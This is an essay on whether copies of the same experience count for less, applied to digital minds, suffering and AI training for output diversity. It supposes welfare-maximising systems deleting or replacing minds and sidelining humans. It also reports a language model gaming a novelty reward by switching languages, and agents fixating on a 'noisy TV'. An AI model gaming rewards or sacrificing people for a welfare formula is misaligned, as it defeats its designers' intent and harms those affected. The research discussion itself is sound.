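| 10,000 costing 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 1 |
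| 100 costing 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 67 | 10 |
| 4 costing 2,500 | 50 | 200 | 116 | 50 |
| 1 costing 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The linear system builds 10,000 tiny minds, the logarithmic system builds four large ones, and the indicator system puts everything into a single mind. If the tiny minds could all be different, they would be worth 10,000 under every rule. A system has reason to concentrate resources in one or a few minds mainly when new types are hard to find, or when designers have prevented trivial variants from counting as new types.

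Experiences could perhaps be made much more intense than human ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments, for example in a fire, but no single meal or sexual encounter adds nearly as much to those chances. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers could remove that limit on pleasure. They could also remove boredom and tolerance, which weaken a pleasure as it continues.

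*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the paper seems to conflate individuals who outweigh us with groups that do, because its first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous. The distinction matters little under the linear rule, which counts a million copies as much as one mind with a million times the welfare. Under the logarithmic rule, the copies count only about 20 times as much as one of them.

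*The Saturation View* discounts intensity as well as number, but it lets experiences with more welfare reach more cells, which restores part of the reward for concentrating welfare in fewer experiences. In its nine-cell model, a thousand barely good experiences with a welfare of 0.005 each reach only the centre cell and have a total value of 0.83. A single edge-type experience with a welfare of 5, the same total, reaches six cells and has a value of 2.73.

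### When copies are cheap

So far every copy has used the same amount of resources, including the first. In practice the first would probably use more, because it requires designing a mind or scanning a brain. Suppose setting up each type in the original example takes 40 units, in addition to the units used for copies. The logarithmic system then makes 57 copies of the best experience and nothing else, for a value of 58.6. Adding the second type would leave only 17 units for copies, for a value of at most 52.7. With ten times the budget, the system would again make all three types. A discount for copies therefore doesn't rule out a monoculture if setting up each type takes many resources and the system's budget is small.

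Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, describes a similar choice. A society is sending ships to distant stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will found a colony of about a million people. It can build many more ships if they all carry genetically identical sets of embryos. Livermore argues that diversity of experience is a reason to prefer fewer but unique colonies, even if the identical plan produces more total welfare and none of the colonists mind having near-duplicates elsewhere.

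Suppose the society can build 100 identical colonies or 60 unique ones. The colonists' lives would differ in small ways even with identical founders, so nearly every experience they had would be a new type. All three rules then give the 100 colonies the higher value, and only a similarity discount could reverse this.

Livermore also mentions, but sets aside, the insurance argument that different populations might be less likely to fail together. Diversity helps a linear system only if survivors can resettle the empty stars, because then it matters that at least one colony survives. Without resettlement, the expected number of surviving colonies is 90 whether a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of destroying all 100 identical colonies or each of 100 different colonies has its own 10% risk.

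Digital minds that are easy to copy are also easy to replace. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who deletes a digital mind can immediately put a copy of the newest edition in its place, and they expect economic pressure to make this common. A welfare-maximising system would make replacements to increase total welfare. If its computers were already running the mixture of 49, 29 and 19, the linear system would replace the 48 experiences of the second and third types with copies of the best. If they were running 97 copies of the best, the logarithmic system would end 48 of them to make room for the other types, and the indicator system would end 96.

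No choice of *g* prevents this, because the formula has no term for the harm of ending a life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young when one could have lived long may be a serious deprivation. If the designers included that harm, the system would replace minds less readily, but it would still replace them whenever the gain was large enough.

Existing humans face the same danger. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view we should transfer everything to super-beneficiaries, even if humanity then dies out. They recommend a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources, so a linear system would lose about 0.01% of the value it could achieve. A discount for copies gives the system a further reason to keep humans, since our experiences would be unlike those of most digital minds. But this protects us only a little, because the system could probably find other new types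 of mind that need fewer resources than we do.

People could also use copying to increase their own claims on others. If every digital mind received an equal basic income, anyone who could make copies could exhaust the budget. Shulman and Bostrom expect similar problems with voting and suggest, as one option, that people who duplicate themselves should have to share their voting power with the copies.

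### Copying someone after they have been happy

A plan to make copies later can increase someone's claim to resources now. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, imagine six people dividing a pie. The first slice gives whoever eats it 32 units of enjoyment, the second 16, the third 8 and so on, so giving everyone one slice produces the most enjoyment. Then one of the six announces plans to be divided by doctors into a hundred people next week.

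On a view the philosopher David Lewis defended, the hundred people already exist and share one body until the division. Giving this body the whole pie instead of one slice adds 31 units of enjoyment for each of the hundred, or 3,100 in all. The other five people lose 160 in total. Under a theory that adds up welfare person by person, the patient should therefore get the whole pie, even though the patient will have digested it before the operation.

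In another of Briggs and Nolan's cases, a dying patient could go through a machine that divides them in two. It doesn't lengthen life, and it causes chronic pain that gets worse with each pass. Suppose the patient's whole life is worth 100, and each pass leaves both resulting people with lives worth 51% as much. If everyone goes through ten times, there are 1,024 people with lives worth about 0.12 each. The total rises to 122, although each person would have been better off if nobody had used the machine.

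We can avoid both results by counting experiences instead of people. Only one brain enjoys the patient's share of the pie, so dividing the patient next week doesn't create another enjoyment of it. The dying patient's happy past also occurred only once, and the machine adds only many painful last days. Briggs and Nolan likewise think a maximiser could measure the welfare of "person-stages", the temporal parts that make up a person.

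This has a drawback if, as some philosophers think, the value of a life depends on its shape. David Velleman compares a life that rises from misery to contentment with one that runs the other way. He thinks the first is better for the person living it, even if both contain equally good moments. Designers who agreed with him might tell a system to evaluate whole lives. If they also counted people in Lewis's way, the system could run one long, happy life and make a thousand copies of the person just before the end. It would then count the happy life a thousand times, even though it ran that life only once.

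A system that added up welfare person by person might not even have to make copies. Lewis also imagined a man called Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes so much that nothing of his earlier personality remains after 137 years. On Lewis's view, every 137-year stretch of his life is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people are present on his 300th birthday, and the system could pursue an infinite total by letting one program change slowly.

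### What already exists elsewhere

The logarithmic system made 49 copies of the best experience because none existed anywhere else. If another civilisation had already made a thousand, the system should make no more and divide its 97 units between the other two types, making 58 and 39 copies. This would add about 57 units of value. If the system had no information about those copies and kept to the original plan, it would add about 47.

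The colonists who lost contact with Earth faced the same ignorance. In the forum discussion of *The Saturation View*, Tobias Häberli objects to the theory's dependence on unknowable facts. A maximiser could still act on probabilities. If the system thinks there is an even chance that the thousand copies exist, it should make about 33, 39 and 25 copies of the three types. The best experience gets only the second-highest number because there is an even chance that another copy would add almost nothing. Häberli is right that the possible existence of the thousand copies is a strange reason to make fewer people happy in the best way available. The system would also have a reason to divert resources from running experiences to searching distant galaxies for copies, which the linear system would not need to do.

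### Variety as a public good

Individuals have much less reason than a central planner to create variety. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible. They may all choose the same life, or a small set of the best experiences, and together create a world far more uniform than any of them would like.

For example, suppose a hundred people can each choose between the best possible life, worth 10, and a unique life, worth 9. Under the logarithmic rule, the world is worth 67 if they all choose the best life and 900 if they all choose unique lives. Suppose also that each person cares about the world's value 1% as much as about their own welfare. If only one person switches from the best life to a unique one, they give up 1 unit and raise the world's value by about 9, which is worth only 0.09 to them. If everyone switches, each person gives up 1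 unit and gains the equivalent of 8.3.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so acting alone, each chooses the simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, an outcome each considers a thousand times better.

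Such agreements are hard to maintain because each person would rather let everyone else contribute. In the example with a hundred lives, someone who breaks the agreement and takes the best life gains a full unit and loses almost nothing from the reduced variety. Forethought finds voluntary contracts surprisingly weak. People might even alter their minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Forethought is more hopeful about governments that tax people to fund what they vote for. It warns that the argument depends on what people want, since those who always spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods wouldn't spend more if an agreement made those goods cheaper.

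Variety also needs a kind of coordination that Forethought's example doesn't. The galaxy owners can all do the same thing, but the hundred people each have to do something different, so they need a way to decide who lives which life. A single welfare-maximising system could assign the lives, but a hundred AI assistants, each doing the best for its own user, would face the same coordination problem as the people.

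Forethought suggests that people who can't communicate might still cooperate by reasoning that others who think as they do will make the same choice. This removes the incentive to leave contributing to others, because someone who decides not to contribute should expect those others not to contribute either. But making the same choice is a problem when the goal is variety. If a thousand identical systems in different galaxies all work out which new experience is best, they will all create the same one. They would do better to choose at random, which would produce about 632 different types if there were a thousand equally good ones to choose from.

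## Copies of suffering

The systems in the last section were deciding what happiness to create. The formula *v* × *g*(*n*) also applies when *v* is negative, so with a discount for copies, each additional copy of a painful experience counts for less than the one before. Suppose there are a million copies of one painful experience, each with a badness of 1.

| Change | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
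|---|---|---|---|
| One more copy: badness added | 1 | 0.0000014 | 0 |
| Ending half the copies: badness removed | 500,000 | about 1 | 0 |
| Ending all but one: badness removed | 999,999 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Ending the last copy: badness removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bostrom's case of the copied brain in pain counts against the indicator rule and, with a million copies, almost as strongly against the logarithmic rule. Although a second copy still adds 0.585 under the logarithmic rule, the rule implies that ending the pain of 500,000 of the million sufferers does no more good than ending the pain of the last one left.

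These figures mainly concern digital minds, but a discount for similar experiences would also apply to animals. If cows' lives are as alike as Kent suggests they may be, a strong enough discount would make the suffering on large farms count for less.

### What a maximiser would do about pain

Suppose a welfare-maximising system must cause either a new, very mild pain or one more copy of a severe pain that already has a million copies. Under the logarithmic rule, the system should choose the severe pain unless it is more than about 690,000 times as bad as the mild one. Under the indicator rule, it should choose the severe pain however bad it is.

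The system would also have a reason to make pains identical. If it has to cause 1,000 different pains worth −1 each, the total is −1,000 under every rule. Replacing them with 1,000 copies of one pain ten times as bad changes the total to −10,000 under the linear rule, but to about −100 under the logarithmic rule and −10 under the indicator rule. This is the reverse of the one-bit problem, where the system gains by adding trivial differences between happy experiences.

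When relieving pain, the system would concentrate on types it could eliminate. If two kinds of pain have 1,000 copies each, and there are enough resources to end 1,000 of the 2,000, every way of dividing the effort is equally good under the linear rule. Under the logarithmic rule, eliminating one kind gains 9.97, while ending half of each gains only 2. Under the indicator rule, the gains are 1 and 0, respectively. The system would tend to leave common pains until last, because each takes so many rescues to eliminate.

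Discounting also makes the system more willing to risk creating many copies of a pain. Under the logarithmic rule, a 50% chance of a million copies is no worse than 1,000 copies for certain, although the expected number of copies is 500 times as large.

### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

*The Saturation View* tests these judgments with two imagined worlds. In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each suffer a distinctive torture, some slightly worse than others. Uniform Hell contains the same number of people, all of them copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. If Diverse Hell has three lives worth −10, −9 and −8, its total is −27 under every rule. Uniform Hell is worth −30 under the linear rule, −20 under the logarithmic rule and −10 under the indicator rule, so only the linear rule ranks Uniform Hell as worse.

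MacAskill intuitively judges Diverse Hell to be worse, though he finds this less clear than the matching judgment about happy worlds. He notes that traditional hells, such as Dante's *Inferno* and the Buddhist Naraka, usually contain many different torments. But their creators often wanted each punishment to fit a sin, which may explain the variety, and the myth of Sisyphus, who rolls a boulder uphill forever, is frightening partly because of its repetition.

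Thornley's complaint about sacrificing people's welfare to a pattern is harder to answer here, because turning Diverse Hell into Uniform Hell means torturing nearly everybody more severely, and both discounting rules count that as an improvement. MacAskill's argument from choices within one life does little to answer the complaint. Someone who faces a very long punishment and won't remember earlier sessions has no obvious reason to choose the worst torture every time over a range of slightly milder ones.

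In the forum discussion of *The Saturation View*, a commenter called JKM replaces joy with torture in MacAskill's case for variety. JKM would choose a slightly milder torture alone over alternating it with the worst possible torture, and doubts that we could justify valuing variety only among good things. However, a theory that treats good and bad symmetrically implies the same choice, because on such a theory variety among pains makes the world worse. The two Hells are a better test because the uniform one contains more suffering.

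### Discounting happiness but not suffering

One response is to discount copies of good experiences but count every bad one in full. *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit 2016) considers views on which each extra good life adds less value, up to some limit. Parfit objects that this isn't true of lives full of suffering: "The badness of more such suffering would never decline." He also thinks we can't plausibly apply the discount only to good lives, so he rejects the discount altogether.

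Parfit was discussing people at the same level of wellbeing, whether or not they were copies. His claim about suffering still seems to apply to copies, since the millionth copy suffers as much as the first. His claim that the discount can't apply to good lives alone needs more support, which Beard and Kaczmarek provide in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. They describe a population that is very good overall, with many happy lives and a few bad ones. If only the good lives have diminishing value, adding more groups with the same mix can eventually make the world very bad.

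Suppose each identical run of a simulated town contains one joyful experience worth 100 and one painful experience worth −1, and we apply the logarithmic rule only to the joy.

| Runs of the town | Value of joy | Value of pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1 | 99 |
| 143 | 717 | −143 | 574 |
| 997 | 996.3 | −997 | −0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,993 | −1,000,000 | −998,007 |

A system following this rule would stop at 143 runs. If it kept going, by the 997th run the world would be worse than if nobody had ever run the program, even though every town is as good as the first. If we counted both joy and pain linearly, every run would add 99.

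MacAskill considers the same option for his own theory and points out that value would then have an upper limit but no lower one. Preventing the worst outcomes would dominate every decision, even when they were extremely unlikely, which is the kind of fanaticism his theory avoids for good outcomes.

We can see this by changing his nine-cell model so that suffering counts linearly. The best possible world is still worth just under 9. Consider a gamble that almost certainly produces that world but has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10^13 units of suffering. Its expected value is about −9,991, so the modified theory would rank a guaranteed world with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness above the gamble. The 10^13 units needn't include anything terrible, because 10^16 experiences worth −0.001 each would be enough. If happiness also counted linearly, a large enough utopia could make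 up for the risk, but in this model no amount of happiness can.

### Putting a limit on the badness of suffering

The default version of MacAskill's theory caps suffering in the same way as happiness, which leads to what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. In the nine-cell model, once the left-hand edge type has 36,000 units of suffering, any amount of further suffering of that type lowers the world's value by at most 0.001. One barely good experience with a welfare of 0.005 raises the world's value by almost 0.005, if the centre cell has no happiness yet. The theory therefore implies that adding the good experience and a trillion more tortures of that type would improve the world.

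MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory is how it treats very bad worlds. Häberli thinks MacAskill still understates how unintuitive it is to count repeated suffering for less, since torture is just as bad for the victim even if similar torture has happened before. A defender can again distinguish how bad an experience is for someone from how much it adds to the world, but that distinction is harder to accept when the people whose experiences count for little are suffering than when they are happy.

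The default also limits how much one kind of torture can matter. If happiness nearly fills the space, unlimited suffering of a type at its edge lowers the total from 9 to 3, so the world still counts as good. MacAskill again defends this by saying that such cases would involve astronomical numbers in the full theory.

He mentions two other ways to limit suffering. The first is a larger cap for suffering than for happiness. The second, from his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, is to keep many types of good experience but treat all bad experiences as a single type. The table compares these with the earlier options by showing how much badness one more torture with welfare −6 adds when the left-hand edge type already contains 36,000 units of suffering.

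| How suffering counts | Torture of the existing type | Torture of the right-hand edge type | Limit on total badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 6 | 6 | None |
| With the same cap as happiness | 0.0000002 | 1.5 | 9 |
| With a cap 100 times as large | 0.0016 | 3.0 | 900 |
| As one type | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 9 |

The row for the larger cap uses the function 100*x*/(*x* + 100), which gives the first small pains the same weight as before but starts the discount much later. Further suffering of the existing type counts for as little as in the original example only after about 360 million units, instead of 36,000.

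But with the larger cap, about 9.1 units of left-hand edge suffering outweigh the best possible world. MacAskill acknowledges that no number of happy lives could then make up for a certain amount and variety of suffering, and he isn't sure whether this is a problem. Many people who prioritize preventing suffering already believe that some suffering can't be outweighed. The 9.1 figure depends on the toy model, and the threshold could be far higher in a realistic version.

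If all suffering is treated as one type, variety makes pain no worse, so Uniform Hell is worse than Diverse Hell simply because it contains more suffering. But unrelated pains then reduce each other's weight, so torture would count for little in a world with enough headaches. In the table, the torture of the right-hand edge type loses nearly all its weight because of suffering that is nothing like it.

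### Does every lower limit make suffering cheap?

MacAskill argues that any theory with a lower bound on value faces a similar problem if we rank gambles by expected value. His example has four steps:

1. Let *b* be the value of adding one barely good life to an empty universe. If value has a lower bound that enough suffering can approach, there is some amount of suffering after which anything worse lowers the world's value by less than *b*.
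2. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is empty or already contains that much suffering.
3. You can do nothing, or you can do something that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't.
4. Acting has an expected gain of *b*/2 and an expected loss of less than *b*/2, so acting is better.

The argument doesn't depend on copies or variety. It also applies to a theory that adds up all welfare to get a total *T*, then sets the value of the world at *T*/(1 + |*T*|), which always lies between −1 and 1. If *T* is already −10^15, adding a trillion lives worth −1 each lowers the value by about 10^−18. Adding one life worth 0.001 to an empty universe raises it by about 0.001. The theory therefore implies that one should act, as MacAskill says.

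However, this theory never recommends adding both the trillion bad lives and the barely good one to the same world, because that always lowers *T*. It goes wrong only when the benefit and the harm occur in different possible worlds. The Saturation View caps good and bad separately, so it can recommend the trade even when nothing is uncertain. MacAskill thinks the gamble is at least as implausible as what his theory implies. The gamble is certainly bad, but a theory that gets only the gamble wrong has one fewer problem.

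Removing the lower bound does not always solve the problem. The logarithmic rule has no lower bound, yet if 300 trillion copies of a pain worth −1 exist, a trillion more add only 0.0048 units of badness. One new pleasure worth 0.005 would outweigh the added trillion. The rule is also fanatical about suffering, since even a tiny risk can be worse than any guaranteed harm if it involves enough copies. The linear rule has only this second problem.

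*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls a theory negatively reckless if it prefers many years of certain suffering to a tiny chance of many more years, however small that chance is, provided the number of years is large enough. A negatively timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly higher chance of suffering in exchange for vastly less of it. If we rank gambles by expected value, a theory with no lower bound on value is negatively reckless, and a theory with one is negatively timid. The nine-cell model gives an example of timidity: a 50% chance of unlimited suffering is better than a 50.1% chance of 36,000 units, if the suffering is spread evenly over the eight outer types in both cases. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, but they are especially sceptical of a lower bound because extra years of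 a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

Some theorists add up welfare in the ordinary way and apply a bound only when they compare gambles. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that such theories sometimes recommend gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose a gamble has two equally likely outcomes. Ann gains 1 unit of welfare if the rest of the universe has a total welfare of zero, and loses 2 if it already contains enormous suffering. Her expected welfare falls by half a unit and nobody else is affected, but a bounded theory gives her loss almost no weight and recommends the gamble.

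We could instead give up expected value and ignore very small probabilities. Suffering could then count linearly without one-in-a-billion risks dominating every decision. But small risks add up across copies. Suppose a system decides separately about each of a billion independent runs, and each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing agony. The system will ignore the risk every time, even though the chance that at least one run causes agony is about 63%. Kosonen describes a similar case in which someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The chance of hitting any particular person is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody.

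### Could valuing variety lead to worse suffering?

People who give priority to reducing suffering have a further reason to distrust variety. A life that swings between ecstasy and agony contains a wider range of feelings than a calm one, so they worry that a civilisation that values variety will widen the range and produce worse suffering.

As with unequal lives, swings in welfare create new types of experience under the logarithmic and indicator rules but not under the Saturation View. A hundred identical calm moments worth 5 each total 33 under the logarithmic rule and 5 under the indicator rule. A hundred different moments ranging from −94 to 104, with the same average, total 500 under both rules, even though 47 of them are painful. But a system could reach 500 without the painful moments by putting a different flower in each calm one.

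A more serious danger comes from searching for new experiences. Suppose each untested design for a mind has a 1% chance of producing agony. A system that creates a thousand different kinds of mind for the sake of variety would, on average, produce agony in about ten of them. A linear system may also experiment at first, but once it finds a good design, it can copy that design without further risk of this kind.

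Designers could reduce the danger by allowing only small changes to experiences known to be good. That would rule out most of the variety MacAskill has in mind, which includes experiences quite unlike human ones.

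## Experiments with systems trained to value or ignore variety

No experiment has given an AI a goal defined in terms of conscious experiences. Nobody can currently run one, because nobody can check whether a program has them. The nearest evidence comes from systems that earn reward for the places they visit in a simulated world or for the text they write. Their designers also have to decide how much reward a repeat earns and what counts as a repeat.

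In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Designers usually add up the rewards for every state, or situation, the system visits, even if it has been there before. This applies the linear rule to states. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) instead uses rewards that shrink when the system has already visited similar states. The Saturation View treats good experiences in much the same way. One of the paper's applications is biodiversity monitoring, where surveying the same clearing a second time adds little information.

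### Bonuses for rarely visited states

An agent that earns reward only at a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so designers often add a small bonus for states the agent has rarely visited. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) builds on a version in which the bonus is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits to the state. If the first visit earns 1 unit, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. A thousand visits earn about 62 units in total, and a million earn about 2,000. The total grows without limit, and the discount is much milder than the logarithm's.

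Exact counting fails in video games, where a state is a whole screen of pixels. The same screen hardly ever appears twice, so almost every screen has a count of zero and is treated as new. This is the one-bit problem again, although here nobody is trying to exploit it.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a "pseudo-count". A statistical model estimates the probability of each screen, and they compare its estimate before seeing the screen (*p*) with its estimate after seeing it once more (*p*′):

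pseudo-count = *p*(1 − *p*′)/(*p*′ − *p*)

If the estimate rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1, and if it rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. A model that treats similar screens alike can give a high pseudo-count to a screen that has never appeared. In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near zero and rose with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time.

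The bonus helped most in Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. This was partly because new rooms look different from old ones, so novelty on the screen usually meant progress.

### The noisy TV

Designers can also define novelty as surprise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents to predict what they would see next and rewarded them for their prediction errors. Familiar places become predictable, so the reward for visiting them fades. In a nine-room maze, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while most agents that also earned the curiosity reward learned to reach it every time.

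The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Even a perfect model can't predict a random picture, so the errors never go away, and an agent can keep earning reward without going anywhere.

Burda and colleagues measured how often the agents reached the goal as training went on. The TV slowed learning drastically, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers hadn't seen the problem in ordinary games, and they built this maze to demonstrate it.

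*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measures the attraction more directly. In a small grid world, an agent rewarded for novelty spent two to four times as long in the TV's room as an agent trained to reach specified goals. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but the TV's noise created many of the extra states, so the higher percentage is not good evidence of better exploration. The TV had a smaller effect on task performance, lowering the success rate by about 11% for the novelty-seeking agent and 8% for the other.

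The random pictures on the TV are the closest observed parallel to trivial variants of an experience, since each one counts as new and none of them matters. The parallel understates the danger because the agents could only use a TV that somebody had put in the maze, whereas a welfare-maximising system could design whatever variants took the fewest resources to produce.

Researchers have tried several remedies, some of which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews:

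- Agents can ignore whatever their actions don't affect. This hides an ordinary TV, but not one for which the agent holds the remote control.
- Agents can count visits. This reliably avoided TVs in small grid worlds, but it isn't feasible in environments with very many different states.
- Agents can earn reward for *improving* their predictions. Nobody can get better at predicting a random channel, so watching it eventually earns nothing.

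The last idea dates from 1991. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new version of it and still describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. *CIG* (2026) proposes another exploration method and tests it on TVs that the agent can switch by itself.

Rewarding a system for improving its predictions would partly solve the problem of the gardens. Once the system has learned how the flower's colour varies, it would get no reward for adding another shade of red. But it would also get no reward for any happy experience it could already predict, even the first of its kind, so this reward is a poor guide to what is worth creating.

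### Why language models give similar answers

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to write answers that people rate highly. Each answer normally gets its own score, so giving the same good answer every time doesn't lower the model's scores.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with a score of 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page,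 word for word.

These scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But we can't tell from a score of 0.8 whether two answers are copies or different ideas in the same style.

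Counting ideas gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a human comparison for these requests, so it is unknown whether people would give more varied answers.

The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about whether a remedy works. When the researchers asked the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over, nearly tripled from 43.7 to 120.2. The other, the effective number of ideas, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

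Preference training seems to be one cause of the convergence. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems at successive stages of its training. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the embeddings of its continuations. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences between pairs of answers.

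They trace the convergence partly to the raters. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Training on such ratings in effect raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. If the power were 5, a joke twice as likely as another, equally good one would become 32 times as likely.

It is less clear how much diversity each stage of training removes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on examples preserves diversity and preference training reduces it, but Tulu-3 had lost more than half its diversity before preference training began. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

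Models keep much of their variety after training. *Verbalized Sampling* recovers it by asking for several answers and their probabilities instead of one answer. With this prompt, Tulu-3's diversity stayed around 30% after preference training, and across a range of models, diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with an ordinary prompt. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a set of answers. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with the ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list of jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also finds that the method does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

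### Training that rewards variety

To reward variety during training, researchers need a definition of a duplicate. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are duplicates. The team labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, which agreed with their labels on 79% of the other 100.

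Their benchmark also applies the indicator rule, giving zero to any answer equivalent to an earlier one. Later answers count for less, since a user may not ask for them. If each answer would score 10 on its own, ten different answers score 10 overall, while ten equivalent ones score 2.24. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74, but its answers were poor enough that it scored slightly below GPT-4o overall.

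Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar classifier to compute a training reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. A model writes eight answers to each request, and each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. The researchers also tried a reward based on wording, which is higher if an answer's four-word sequences appear in none of the others. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

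| Reward | Distinct answers out of 10, by meaning | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Quality × new wording | 3.59 | 95.6% | 53.8% |
| Quality × new meaning | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, but a count of four-word sequences barely changed. Rewarding new wording recovered less than half of the lost answers, while rewarding new meaning recovered all of them. The results depended on how rewards were scaled as well as how duplicates were defined. When Li and colleagues kept a standard step that rescales the rewards within each group, the reward for new meaning produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

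In mathematics, the model often exploited the reward for new wording by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. These changes altered the text but not the solution, and the model solved slightly fewer problems on its first attempt than one trained only for correctness (22.5% against 23.4%). A model rewarded for new meaning solved 26.9%.

The reward for new meaning doesn't match any of the three rules for copies. If all eight answers are equally good, *m* equivalent ones earn *m*(8 − *m*)/7 in total. The total rises from 1 for one answer to 1.71 for two and 2.29 for four, then falls with each further copy, reaching zero at eight. The count also starts again with each group of eight, so a model could give the same eight answers every day without penalty.

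Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count how often the model gives each answer throughout training. They use mathematics problems, treat mathematically equal answers as duplicates, and add the older bonus of 1/√*N*, which is larger for answers the model has rarely given before. To discourage the model from collecting the bonus by writing odd answers, they let the bonus influence the reasoning but not the final answer. The model solved more of the training problems but didn't do consistently better on new ones. A version that also penalised frequent answers worked better.

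They also distinguish trying many answers during training from continuing to vary them afterwards. A model can do the first without the second, so they designed another reward that penalises repeats within the latest batch of answers. Someone who wanted a system to fill the world with varied experiences would need this kind of reward, since the earlier one may only help the system find the one answer it settles on.

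Newer methods include more safeguards. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer in six numbered roles and rewards each answer for its distance in meaning from the *nearest* other answer, so five identical answers get no credit for differing from a sixth. An answer gets this reward only if it is good enough, and the training also penalizes excessive length, switching languages and odd formatting. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its average score on general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points.

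Crude measures of variety sometimes work. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model partly for the number of phrases that signal a new line of reasoning. The model could easily use these phrases without changing its reasoning, but in a sample of its output, 83% of them introduced a real change.

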